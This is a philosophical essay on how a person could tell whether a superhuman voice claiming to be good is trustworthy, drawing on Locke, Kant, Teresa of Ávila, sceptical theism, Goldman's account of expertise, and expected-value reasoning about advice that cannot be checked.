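A deceiver at grade 4 could produce the same feeling of certainty, so the feeling would be no evidence that the being was good. This would be true even if, as a defender could reply, only God can cause a genuine experience of God. Only the sun can cause sunburn, but a sunlamp can leave skin looking exactly the same, and someone who had forgotten how she spent the afternoon couldn't tell which had caused her burn. Ockham's theory has a similar weakness. According to Leitz, Ockham thought God could make a person believe that an absent thing was present, but classed this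 as a different kind of mental act from perceiving it. The person would not notice the difference.

An all-powerful good being could go further and prevent every other being from producing that feeling, which would make it a perfectly reliable sign. But to use it as a test, the questioner would have to know that nobody could counterfeit it, and a deceiver could make her feel certain of that too.

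John of Mirecourt, who taught in Paris at about the same time as Autrecourt, apparently thought that God couldn't plant a belief directly. According to the historian Robert Pasnau, whom Leitz quotes, Mirecourt held that an imposed thought would not really be the person's own. That would rule out implanted errors, but it would also seem to rule out implanted knowledge. It still wouldn't protect the questioner, because Mirecourt allowed that God could make people judge wrongly indirectly, for example by causing a fluid in the eye.

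Perhaps the questioner can have knowledge without being able to tell genuine certainty from counterfeit. Externalists about knowledge hold that something the believer isn't aware of can justify a belief. On one version, a belief counts as knowledge if it is true and a reliable process produced it. Suppose a good being that never implants falsehoods makes Ruth certain that it is good, and a deceiver makes Naomi certain that it is good. Their certainty feels exactly the same. On this version, Ruth's belief counts as knowledge and Naomi's doesn't, although neither woman can tell which position she is in.

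Alvin Plantinga takes a related approach to Christian belief. He argues that if Christianity is true, God has probably given people a way to know that it is, even if they have no argument for it. A critic who denies that such believers have this knowledge would therefore have to show that Christianity is false, or at least unlikely. Plantinga's argument doesn't show that Christianity is true, and he doesn't claim that it does.

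Whether Ruth's belief is reliable depends on how one describes the process that produced it. Implantation by a good being always produces true beliefs, but implantation by powerful beings in general may often produce false ones. If deceivers are common and Ruth happened to meet the one good being, her belief looks more like a lucky guess. Even if she does know that the voice is good, she may be unable to find out whether she knows it, which Leitz mentions as an objection to externalism in general.

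She also has a reason to worry if she learns about Naomi. Suppose 100 people each feel certain that a voice has told them the truth, but the voices disagree so much that at most 50 can be right. Someone who knew only that she was one of the 100 should be no more than 50 per cent confident that her voice told the truth. To be more confident, she would need evidence besides her feeling of certainty. The sixteenth-century nun Teresa of Ávila looked for such evidence when she described the marks of a true vision.

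## Do commands and deeds reveal more than words?

Teresa needed marks of a true vision because she and the nuns she wrote for had to decide how to respond to their visions. Religious communities had long faced this problem. Besides what a voice said, they considered what it wanted people to do and what became of those who trusted it.

### Prophets and spirits

In Deuteronomy, a sign that comes true doesn't vindicate a prophet, though a failed prediction counts against him. In chapter 13, Moses tells the Israelites not to listen to a prophet who invites them to follow other gods, even if the sign he announced comes true, because God is testing their love. A few chapters later, Moses adds that if a prophet speaks in God's name and his prediction fails, the message did not come from God.

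This rule assumes that the false prophet wants to draw people to other gods. He would eventually have to say so, and the Israelites already know that worshipping other gods is wrong. A false prophet with some other aim can go undetected. In Jeremiah 28, the prophet Hananiah announces that God will bring the exiles home from Babylon within two years, and Jeremiah contradicts him. Both speak in the name of the same God, so the rule can't show which to believe. Jeremiah says that people will recognise a prophet of peace when his prophecy comes true, but his listeners might have had to wait two years to find out.

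The writer of the New Testament's first letter of John tells his readers to judge whether a spirit is from God by whether it confesses that Jesus Christ has come in the flesh. He was apparently worried about teachers who denied this. It was a good test against them because they couldn't make the confession without giving up the belief they wanted to spread.

A spirit that wanted something else could still say the words. In Mark's gospel, an unclean spirit calls Jesus "the Holy One of God". That is not quite the confession the letter requires, but it suggests that early Christians thought hostile spirits could say true things about Jesus.

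### What the devil could not or would not do

In *The Interior Castle*, which Leitz quotes, Teresa tests a vision by its effects on the person who has it. She describes a keen pain of longing for God that comes with peace and joy. She thinks the devil can produce pleasure that seems spiritual, but that any suffering he causes brings anxiety and struggle instead of peace. She also thinks he could not keep up an illusion for as long as some true visions last, or do the soul as much good.

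Teresa trusts some experiences more than others. In one kind, a person is aware of God's presence without seeing anything. In another, the person sees an image, and Teresa warns that the devil, "a clever painter", could show them a living image of Christ. Some people also piece together such images themselves. Teresa advises ignoring these self-made images, because they are forgotten faster than dreams and move people less than a sacred picture does.

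Some of these tests work only if the devil's abilities are limited. Teresa follows Aquinas, who thought demons could act only on bodies and the senses, so her devil can paint a picture but can't give peace to the soul. A being at grade 4 on this report's scale has no such limit, so it could supply the pain, the peace and the sense of an unseen presence.

The test of lasting benefit also depends on what the devil wants. If he wants to ruin souls, he defeats his own purpose by improving one, and this could be true even if his power is unlimited. But a deceiver might improve a nun's character for ten years to gain influence over her convent.

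The benefit also has to be something the deceiver dislikes. Teresa says that one benefit is that the soul resolves to suffer for God and longs to bear many crosses. That may well be a benefit if there is a God who wants it, but a being that enjoyed watching people suffer would welcome it too.

### Does greater power show a better source?

Christians also appealed to miracles as evidence that a message came from God, but other beings might be able to perform them too. The seventeenth-century archbishop John Tillotson accepted that the devil could work wonders. He said that an angel could, by its own strength, kill 185,000 Assyrians in one night, as one does in the Bible, and that the power of angels is finite but nobody can say where it ends.

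John Locke, in *A Discourse of Miracles*, written in about 1701, looked for a test that doesn't require people to know those limits. Bishop William Fleetwood had defined a miracle as something only God could do. Locke objected that hardly anyone could apply this definition, because they would first have to know that no created being could do the same thing. But he thought people could see which of two powers was greater. When Moses and the Egyptian sorcerers all produced serpents, the spectators couldn't tell who came from God. Then Moses's serpent ate the others, and Moses produced lice, which the sorcerers couldn't do.

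Locke's argument is roughly this.

1. No other power is equal to God's.
2. God's honour and goodness would not let him allow an impostor to outdo his messenger.
3. So if two messengers contradict each other, the one with the greater power comes from God.
4. If only one messenger appears, people may accept his miracles as God's until someone with greater power opposes him.

Without the second step, a contest shows only who is stronger. Suppose the questioner watches two voices compete, one good and one bad. If the good one would win nine times in ten, winning has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of the winner being good. If strength has nothing to do with goodness, the ratio is 1. The contest can help someone who already believes in a God like Locke's identify that God's messenger, but it can't show her that such a God exists.

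The fourth step is riskier for the questioner because she hears only one voice. A deceiver would pass whenever no greater being chose to oppose it.

Fleetwood had himself raised a more general difficulty, in a passage on the Wesley Center Online, a collection of Methodist texts. If a miracle can confirm belief in one God, he asks, could a miracle performed to support belief in several gods not confirm that belief too?

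Locke would say no, because he rejects any message that dishonours the one God or conflicts with morality, whatever miracles accompany it. This invites the objection that his reasoning is circular, since the miracle is supposed to prove the doctrine, but people have to approve the doctrine before they can trust the miracle.

Locke has a reasonable defence, because he uses different parts of the doctrine at each stage. He thinks reason can establish morality and the existence of one God without any miracle. The miracle then supports a further claim that reason could not have discovered. Similarly, an employer might verify what she can in a job application and take the rest on trust.

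A deceiver could preach kindness, heal the sick and make one false claim about what happens after death. Its message would satisfy Locke's moral condition, and its miracles would seem to support the false claim too.

### Commands that morality forbids

In *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), Immanuel Kant argues that if God really spoke to a man, the man could never know that it was God, because nobody can perceive an infinite being with the senses. But he could sometimes know that a voice was not God's. If it commanded something contrary to the moral law, he would have to consider it an illusion, however majestic it seemed.

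Kant's example is Abraham, whom God tells in Genesis to sacrifice his son Isaac. An angel stops Abraham just as he is about to do it. Palmquist and Rudisill (2009), in *Three Perspectives on Abraham’s Defense against Kant’s Charge of Immoral Conduct*, point out that Judaism, Christianity and Islam all praise him for an act that any civil society would normally consider immoral and illegal. According to Kant, Abraham should have replied that he was certain he ought not to kill his good son, but was not and never could be certain that the apparition was God.

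This argument compares how sure Abraham could be of two things. Mahboobi-Arani, in *Kant's Critical Analysis of the Story of Abraham*, connects it with Kant's view that humans can't know things as they are in themselves, so nobody can be certain that a revelation comes from God. Kant made a similar comparison in an earlier book, using the example of an inquisitor who condemns a heretic to death. Bernard (2015), in *What Did Abraham Actually Know?*, quotes the passage, in which Kant asks whether the inquisitor was really sure enough of the revealed doctrine, and of its meaning, to justify killing someone over it.

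*Modern Perspectives on Faith* contrasts Kant with Søren Kierkegaard, whose *Fear and Trembling* (1843) explores the idea that Abraham's duty to God might override ethics. Such a duty might excuse Abraham if the voice was God's, but it wouldn't help him find out whether it was.

Kant's test can rule out that a being is good but can never prove it. Suppose that a good being would never command anything wicked, and that one deceiver in five would do so within a year. A wicked command would then prove that the voice isn't good. A year without one would have a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 0.8, or 1.25, in favour of a good being, which would raise the questioner's confidence in the voice from 50 per cent to about 56. If the only alternative to a good being were a deceiver that would never give such a command, the year wouldn't justify any change in her confidence.

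The test still has an advantage over asking questions. A deceiver can give good answers without losing anything, but if it wants the questioner to poison a well, it may have to tell her to do it. If it keeps quiet to avoid failing the test, the well doesn't get poisoned.

But the voice might get her to do it without giving a command that seems wrong. It could tell her that the bottle contains medicine for the town's water supply, or ask her to leave a sluice gate open at midnight and not mention the village downstream. Her moral judgement can only protect her if she knows what she is doing, and she may be relying on the voice for that knowledge. Kant's test is most useful when she can check for herself the facts that make a command wrong.

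### Reasons beyond human understanding

Kant assumes that a good being would never command something people can see is wrong. Some religious philosophers have given a reason to doubt this while trying to answer an argument against God's existence.

The argument concerns suffering that seems pointless. In William Rowe's example, a forest fire burns a fawn so badly that it dies slowly in agony, and nobody can think of any greater good that required this. Rowe infers that some suffering really is pointless. Since a good and all-powerful God would prevent pointless suffering, he concludes that no such God exists.

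Sceptical theists believe in God but doubt that people know enough about good and evil to draw Rowe's inference. If someone glances into a garage from the street and sees no insects, she can't conclude that there are none. In *Skeptical Theism, Moral Skepticism, and Divine Deception*, Joshua Seigal (2010) explains Stephen Wykstra's principle for such cases. A person may reason from "I see no X" to "There is probably no X" only if she would probably have noticed an X. Sceptical theists say that people would probably not notice God's reasons.

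A voice's reasons for its commands could be beyond the questioner's understanding. If it tells her to kill a stranger, she may be unable to imagine why a good being would want this, and conclude that the voice isn't good. But a chess novice often can't imagine why a grandmaster made a particular move, and the voice may likewise understand far more about good and evil than she does.

A good being might have hidden reasons for giving a command that seems wrong, but this needn't make much difference if such reasons are rare. Suppose a good being would give such a command to one person in 1,000, and a deceiver to one in 20. Hearing the command would then divide the odds that the voice was good by 50. But sceptical theists typically say that nobody can estimate how likely God is to have hidden reasons. If they are right, the questioner can't say how strongly the command counts against the voice.

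She may still know that she ought to refuse. Seigal discusses a reply by Nick Trakakis and Yujin Nagasawa, who limit their scepticism to God's purposes. On their view, someone who can't tell why God would let a child drown can still know that she should rescue the child. This would preserve Kant's advice to Abraham, but not Kant's claim that Abraham could know the voice wasn't God's.

The listener also has reason to be more suspicious of a command to kill than of a failure to prevent a death, because a very powerful being would rarely need a human to kill for it. The being might answer that its reasons for involving her were also beyond her understanding. But a deceiver could say this as easily as a good being, and if she accepts it every time, no command can ever count as evidence against the voice.

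### Could a good being lie?

In 2010 the philosopher Erik Wielenberg argued that sceptical theists should have the same doubts about God's honesty. *Sceptical theism and a lying God* (Law, 2014) defends this argument.

1. According to sceptical theism, people who can't think of a reason for God to allow some evil can't conclude that he has none.
2. By the same reasoning, people who can't think of a reason for God to lie can't conclude that he has none.
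3. So for all they can tell, any given statement by God may be a justified lie.
4. So they can't know that something is true if their only reason to believe it is that God said it.

If God said that Paris was the capital of France, people could check. Wielenberg's conclusion applies to claims they can't check, such as the promise that everyone who believes in Christ will have eternal life. These are the claims for which the questioner most needs to trust the voice.

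God might have a good reason to lie and still choose not to. Law deals with this by considering only reasons that God would be certain to act on. The argument from suffering already assumes some such reasons exist, because one of its premises is that God would be certain to prevent pointless suffering. If people can't see all of God's reasons, they may be missing some that would make him certain to lie.

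In *Sceptical theism and divine truths*, Aaron Segal argues that people can trust God without first ruling out hidden reasons for lying. They might rely on the fact that most statements are true, or that God's past statements have been true. They might also be entitled to believe what others tell them unless they have a particular reason to doubt it.

Law replies that sceptical theism provides such a reason, and gives an example. Sally tells a man something. He then finds out that she drew a ball from an urn before speaking, and had decided to lie if it was black and tell the truth otherwise. He has no idea what proportion of the balls are black. It is normally reasonable for him to take Sally's word, but it isn't in this case.

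Suppose the man had checked 50 earlier statements by Sally, each made after a draw from the same urn with the ball then put back, and found them all true. If he began by treating every proportion of black balls as equally likely, he should now be about 98 per cent sure of her next statement. This supports Segal's appeal to God's past statements, but only if God's reasons for lying are as likely to apply to one subject as another. A being with no reason to lie about the height of a mountain might have an excellent reason to lie about life after death.

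*Wielenberg's Divine Lies, and McBrayer and Swenson's response* (2013) describes another reply, in which Justin McBrayer and Philip Swenson say that God would tell people only the truth, other things being equal, and that sceptical theism only rules out judgements about what he would do all things considered. But Sally also tells the truth, other things being equal, and her listener doesn't know whether other things are equal this time.

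Seigal thinks people don't need to imagine hidden reasons, since they already know of cases in which deception is right. Most people would lie to a murderer who asked where his intended victim was. In one passage of the Bible it is impossible for God to lie, but in another he sends people a "strong delusion". Seigal also suggests that God may have deceived Abraham by giving him the impression that Isaac would die.

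Even if God never lies, he might let others lie. In 1 Kings 22, about 400 prophets promise King Ahab victory in battle. The prophet Micaiah tells him that God has allowed a lying spirit to speak through them all, and Ahab dies in the fighting. Locke was confident that God would never let a lie have greater power behind it than the truth. A sceptical theist can hardly share his confidence, because God might allow this for a reason people can't see.

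Wielenberg's argument is also a problem for the questioner. If a good being might have reasons to lie that she can't foresee, showing that the voice is good would not be enough to show that what it tells her is true.

### What the state of the world shows

If the voice claims to rule the world, the questioner can look at the world, where she will find kindness and cruelty, health and disease. This might seem obviously unlike the work of an all-powerful being that wants everyone to suffer, because such a being would hardly allow so much love, laughter and beauty.

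Law's evil-god challenge depends on this point. It asks why belief in a good god should be much more reasonable than belief in an evil one. Believers in a good god have to explain why there is so much suffering. They often say that good deeds are worth something only if people are free to do wrong, or that hardship builds character. Someone who believed in an evil god could explain the good things in a similar way. An evil god might make people free so that they would be responsible for their cruelty, and might give them children so that they would suffer when they lost them.

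Law thinks that the good in the world is strong evidence against an evil god, and that believers need to explain why the suffering isn't equally strong evidence against a good one. If the world's actual mixture of good and suffering had one chance in 1,000 of occurring under each god, the likelihood ratio would be 1. The mixture would then favour neither god, although it might be a reason to think that the world had no such ruler.

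A critic could say the two cases aren't equal because most people are glad to be alive, which seems odd if an evil god is in charge. But people who are glad to be alive also have more to fear from death. To settle the matter, the questioner would need to know roughly how much good each god would allow. A sceptical theist can't say how much suffering a good god would allow, and an evil god's reasons seem no easier to guess.

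The voice may have had nothing to do with making or running the world, so she would learn more from what it did itself, especially anything a deceiver would not want to do.

### Deeds that cost a deceiver what it wants

In 1 Kings 3, two women each claim to be the mother of the same baby. King Solomon calls for a sword and orders his men to cut the child in two. One woman begs him to give the baby to the other, who tells them to divide it. Solomon decides that the first woman is the mother.

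Solomon's test worked because the impostor didn't see its purpose. If she had, she would also have begged him to spare the child, and he would have needed another way to choose. The real mother lost nothing by begging in the end, because she kept the baby.

A test is harder to cheat if passing it requires a real sacrifice. Economists call an action a costly signal if it shows what someone is like because other kinds of people would lose too much by taking it. Suppose a town needs a treasurer. An honest candidate would serve for the good of the town, but a thief would steal £1,000 a year, beginning next year. The town asks each candidate to pay £1,500 towards a new bridge before taking the job. An honest candidate who is rich and public-spirited may be willing to pay.

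As with the trickster who could steal now or wait a year, the result depends on how patient the thief is. If money loses half its value to him with each year's delay, all his future thefts are worth £1,000 today, so he refuses to pay £1,500. If it loses only a tenth, they are worth £9,000, so he pays. The payment is therefore good evidence against an impatient thief but not a patient one. It also doesn't rule out a forger who can print perfect banknotes, because paying costs him nothing.

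A being with superhuman powers may be like the forger. It could build a thousand bridges without effort, so building them would not show that it had sacrificed anything. To learn about its character, the questioner would have to ask for a deed that conflicted with its aims.

For example, she could ask it to cure malaria, which kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. A being that wanted as many people as possible to suffer as soon as possible would refuse. If the disease disappeared, she could almost rule out that kind of deceiver, unless the voice could fake the reports or her memory of them. But a deceiver that wanted people to worship it would have good reason to cure the disease.

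A questioner could ask a voice to promise to leave for good if she ever told it to go. A deceiver that wanted to control her would lose its chance if it kept that promise. She could test the promise by telling the voice to go. But even if it stayed away for a year, a deceiver might return after two, or speak to her in a different voice and claim to be somebody else.

Even an omnipotent being may have to give up something it wants in order to do a good deed. It can't make people suffer from malaria while they don't have it, so a being that wanted constant suffering would lose something in every healthy year. But if it could make up for those years later and didn't mind the delay, it would have no reason to refuse people good health. A deceiver that planned to torment people forever could be kind for the first 1,000 years and still have endless time left.

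## How should one treat a being one cannot test?

Even if the questioner can't find out whether the voice is good, she still has to decide whether to take its advice. People face a milder version of this problem whenever they rely on a doctor, a lawyer or a mechanic who knows far more than they do.

### Who can tell a doctor from a quack?

In Plato's *Charmides* (W. R. M. Lamb's translation, 1927), Socrates and Critias discuss the idea that temperance is knowing what one knows and what one doesn't. Socrates asks whether someone with only this kind of knowledge could tell a real doctor from an impostor. The examiner would have to ask about health and disease, not knowledge in general, and judge whether the supposed doctor's statements were true and his treatments right. Only another doctor could do that, so Socrates concludes that people can recognise expertise only in their own craft.

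If he is right, the questioner would have to know as much as the voice before she could examine it. But a patient who knows no medicine can at least notice whether she gets better. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a paper that cites this passage, considers what a novice can go on when two experts disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments each expert gives
2. whether other experts agree
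3. what people qualified to judge the experts think of them, including the credentials they have awarded
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. the experts' track records

Goldman doubts that novices can judge most expert arguments directly, because the premises come from a field they don't know. But a novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other doesn't, and infer that the first knows more. The voice would probably beat any human opponent this way whichever side it took, so its victory would not show that it was right. The questioner can still rely on arguments whose every step she can check, such as Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes.

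Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if the people who agree aren't independent. Suppose a guru would endorse a claim 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. His endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If his disciples believe whatever he believes, the agreement of a thousand disciples leaves the ratio at 4. Goldman shows that the same is true of a disciple who follows the guru only some of the time, as long as the disciple is no more likely to follow him when he is right. If an independent expert as reliable as the guru also endorsed the claim, the ratio would rise to 16.

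Like the disciples, people the voice has persuaded add no real evidence, and neither do other voices that belong to the same being. But a chemist who repeated an experiment the voice had described would add real evidence, provided the result could have been different.

Credentials depend on examiners who understand the subject. No human could examine the voice on matters that only it understands. If another superhuman being vouched for the voice, the questioner would need a reason to trust that being too.

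Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs, but a sensible reader would still want to know who paid. The questioner doesn't know what the voice wants. If its advice would give it power over her, she has a reason to be careful, but failing to see what it would gain is a much weaker reason to relax, because its aims may be ones she would never think of.

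Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice may be unable to judge an expert's claim when it is made but can easily check it later. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Few people alive in 2001 could have worked out whether this was true, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it is. Similarly, a patient can't choose the right medicine from tens of thousands, but she can tell that a doctor who regularly does so isn't guessing.

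This is a good answer to Socrates about ability, and Croesus used the same method on Delphi, but it is less helpful for judging character. A doctor who has cured 100 patients will probably try to cure the next one, because hardly any doctors cure 100 people in order to poison the 101st. But the questioner does not know how rare such behaviour is among superhuman beings.

### Refusing to be argued into things

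Even if she can find no mistake in the voice's arguments for its advice, she could decide to ignore them. Scott Alexander, who wrote the story about the cactus person, defends a similar policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013).

When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which also seemed obviously correct, and then the rebuttals of the rebuttals. He got out of this cycle by reading other eccentric historians, whose cases each seemed unanswerable but contradicted one another. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, and another to a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history, and he now accepts what professors of archaeology say.

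Alexander argues that if false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, then being convinced by an argument gives him no evidence for its conclusion (a likelihood ratio of 1). He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, except when he faces notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

The questioner can find out whether she needs a similar exception for the voice. She could ask it to argue one side of a question on Monday and the other on Tuesday. If it convinces her both times, she should stop treating its arguments on that subject as evidence. If it convinces her only once, she learns less, because a deceiver might argue one side badly on purpose so that she keeps trusting its arguments.

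She would also have to ignore any argument the voice gave against the policy. Otherwise it could first persuade her that ignoring good arguments was irrational, and then persuade her of whatever it liked.

*Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, an essay on the website dkl9.net, objects that there are many false claims a clever arguer with ordinary resources couldn't make convincing, so a convincing argument is still some evidence. Suppose a good lawyer could convince a jury of 90 per cent of true claims and 60 per cent of false ones. His success would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. This is a fair point about lawyers, but the ratio gets closer to 1 as the arguer gets better at defending falsehoods, and it would be 1 for a being that could convince her of anything.

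Another dispute concerns why it is reasonable to dismiss an argument without finding the flaw. *Let Me Think About It More* (Ballantyne, 2024) discusses the philosopher Jeremy Fantl's view that being an amateur can help justify this. An amateur should expect some bad arguments to look flawless to her, so she learns little from failing to find a flaw. An expert who couldn't find one would have more reason to worry. Fantl also thinks a person can sometimes know that a claim is true just because it seems obvious.

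Ballantyne agrees that someone can reasonably dismiss an article by industry-funded scientists who deny that smoking causes cancer, even if she can't say where it goes wrong. But he thinks this is reasonable because she knows that the writers may be biased and that independent experts agree smoking causes cancer. An amateur's sense of what is obvious has not developed through experience with the evidence, so she is lucky if it leads her to the truth.

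The questioner can use Ballantyne's reasons when the voice contradicts something human experts have established. But if it tells her what happens after death, experts have no comparable knowledge for her to fall back on. Refusing to listen would keep the voice from misleading her, but it would leave her with whatever opinion she already had, which might be no better.

The policy also shuts out good beings. Suppose one had told a surgeon in 1800 that invisible creatures on his hands were killing his patients. A surgeon who rejected every strange idea would have ignored the warning, and his patients would have kept dying. Alexander acknowledges this kind of drawback. He thinks people who take arguments seriously are more likely to become terrorists or believe in quack medicine, but that only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

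### Accepting only what she can check

The surgeon could have tested the voice's advice, rather than simply believing or ignoring it, by washing his hands before every second operation and counting the deaths. The questioner could make this a general rule, and act on what the voice tells her only after confirming it independently of the voice. She could then use the factors and proofs it gives her, and any cure that doctors had tested.

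This rule protects her from false statements, but the voice can also mislead her by choosing which true statements to make. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, describes a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which tosses to mention. The table gives three possibilities.

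| How the speaker chose | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked three tosses before seeing any results | 89% |
| Looked for heads and named three of them at random | 59% |
| Named every toss that came up heads | 6% |

In the first case, each head is twice as likely if the coin favours heads, so the likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 × 2, or 8. In the last case, the listener can infer that the other seven tosses were tails. Each tail halves the ratio, which reduces it from 8 to 1/16.

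A deceiver could use the same method to send the questioner to sea in the wrong ship. Suppose she has to choose between the *Heron* and the *Swift*, and at first thinks each equally likely to be the safer ship. Twenty independent facts bear on the question, and each doubles the odds in favour of one ship. Fourteen favour the *Heron* and six favour the *Swift*, so if she knew all twenty, she would put the odds at 256 to 1 that the *Heron* was safer.

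The voice wants her to drown, so it tells her only the six facts that favour the *Swift*, such as that the captain is sober and the sails are new. She checks all six at the harbour office and finds that they are true. If she treats them as facts she came across by chance, she will put the odds at 64 to 1 that the *Swift* is safer.

If she knew that the voice was arguing for the *Swift* and would mention everything in its favour, she could learn something from its stopping after six points out of a possible twenty. In a reply to a reader, Yudkowsky similarly argues that a listener should become more confident while a one-sided speaker keeps producing new points, and much less confident when he runs out. But this works only if she knows which side the speaker is on. Another reader commented that anyone who tries to learn from a clever arguer in this way has to be cleverer than he is. A being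 that understood her reasoning could make a weak case for the *Heron* so that she would infer that the *Swift* was safer.

Courts deal with selective evidence by hearing two opposed sides, each with a reason to mention what the other leaves out. The questioner hears only one voice, so she has to find the missing facts herself. Before the voice says anything, she could list everything she would want to know about any ship, then look up the answers for both ships. This would help a great deal with ships, which people have inspected for centuries, but less with a choice nobody had faced before, because she wouldn't know what to put on the list.

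She also shouldn't ignore a fact just because the voice had a reason to mention it. A sober captain still counts in the *Swift*'s favour. Yudkowsky warns that people can use a speaker's motives as an excuse to dismiss any evidence they dislike.

### A decision with uncheckable advice

Sometimes she has to act on the advice before she can check it. Suppose she has a mild cough, and the voice tells her to drink from an unlabelled bottle. If the voice is good, the drink will cure her cough, which is worth 10 points to her. If it is a deceiver, the drink will seriously harm her, which is worth minus 1,000. Leaving the bottle alone is worth 0.

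She is 90 per cent confident that the voice is good. The expected value of drinking is the average of the two results, weighted by how likely each one is:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 9 − 100 = −91

She should therefore leave the bottle alone, even though she thinks the voice is probably good. Drinking is worthwhile only if her confidence that the voice is good is above 1,000/1,010, or about 99 per cent. In general, if following advice gains *G* when the being is good and loses *L* when it is a deceiver, her confidence that it is good has to exceed *L*/(*G* + *L*).

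| Advice | Gain if the being is good | Loss if it is a deceiver | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink this for your cough | 10 | 1,000 | 99% |
| Bet on this horse | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Sleep upstairs tonight, because the river will flood | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

The advice about the flood is worth following even if she strongly distrusts the voice. If she thinks the warning has a 10 per cent chance of being true, going upstairs has an expected value of 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.9 × 10 = 91. So never acting on advice one cannot check can do as much harm as always acting on it.

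The calculation may overstate the risk of drinking, because a deceiver often gives good advice to win trust. If it would poison her only one time in ten and cure her the other nine, the expected value of drinking at 90 per cent confidence would rise from minus 91 to minus 0.1, and she would be almost indifferent. But a deceiver that saves its lies for when they do most damage is especially likely to lie when it offers her a drink.

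She also has to estimate the gains and losses without relying on the voice. If it said the bottle's benefit was worth a billion, and she accepted that figure as her gain if the voice was good, she would need only about one chance in a million that it was good. This resembles Pascal's mugging, a philosophical puzzle in which a stranger promises an enormous reward to someone who doubts that he can deliver it. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent argument against it or met anyone who lived by its conclusion. One possible reply is that a deceiver can promise a billion as easily as 10, so the larger the promise, the less likely she should think it is to be true. It is hard to show that the probability must always fall as fast as the promise grows, but she can still make her estimates without using the voice's figures.

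People can often reduce the risk before deciding. She could have a chemist analyse the drink, or wait to see whether the cough went away. If the voice objected to a harmless delay, she would have reason to be suspicious, although a patient deceiver wouldn't object.

### Where could her initial confidence come from?

The voice's answers can't change her confidence if a perfect deceiver would have given the same ones. Whether she should drink therefore depends on what is at stake and on her prior, meaning how confident she was before questioning the voice that it was good. In the example, her prior was 90 per cent, but she needs a reason for that figure.

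She might begin by giving the voice the trust people normally give one another. The philosopher Tyler Burge, whom Goldman discusses, holds that a person is entitled to accept what someone tells her unless she has stronger reasons not to. Goldman points out that what the listener learns about the speaker can make a large difference. A man resting in his car with his eyes closed might believe someone describing the passing traffic, until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. Burge's principle doesn't provide a percentage either, and someone may be entitled to believe a stranger's directions to the station without being entitled to bet her life on them.

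Experience might let us estimate how reliable human speakers are. Goldman suggests that children learn from experience that people usually know what they are talking about, because a child who hears "cat" can often see both the cat and the speaker looking at it. Adults also learn roughly how often shopkeepers and relatives lie. But this is evidence about humans, who depend on one another and can usually expect to suffer if caught lying. A being that doesn't need anyone may behave differently.

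If she has no relevant experience, she could treat all the possibilities as equally likely, but the result depends on how she divides them. The probability that the voice is good is a half if she lists only "good" and "deceiver", but a quarter if she splits deceivers into those that want worship, those that want suffering and those that want amusement.

Philosophical arguments could also affect her prior. Swinburne's argument that an all-knowing and completely free being must be good would raise it, but only to the extent that she thought the voice was such a being. Information about where the being came from might be more useful. A farmer, for example, expects a puppy from a long line of gentle sheepdogs to be gentle. But if the voice is her only source of information about the being's origins, a deceiver could have made that information up.

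She should also consider why the voice is talking to her at all. Suppose there are 10,000 superhuman beings, of which 9,000 are good and 1,000 are deceivers. One picked at random would have a 90 per cent chance of being good. But suppose only one good being in 1,000 ever tells a human that it is good, while one deceiver in ten does so. Nine good beings and 100 deceivers would then make the claim, and the probability that the voice she hears is good would be 9/109, or about 8 per cent. If good beings were more likely than deceivers to make the claim, the probability would be higher than 90 per cent, but nobody knows which kind is more likely to make it.

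She doesn't always need an exact figure. She should leave the bottle alone whether her confidence is 8 per cent or 90 per cent, because both are below 99. With the flood, both are above 1 per cent, so she should sleep upstairs. The exact figure matters more when she has about as much to gain as to lose, as with the horse, which she should bet on at 90 per cent but not at 8.
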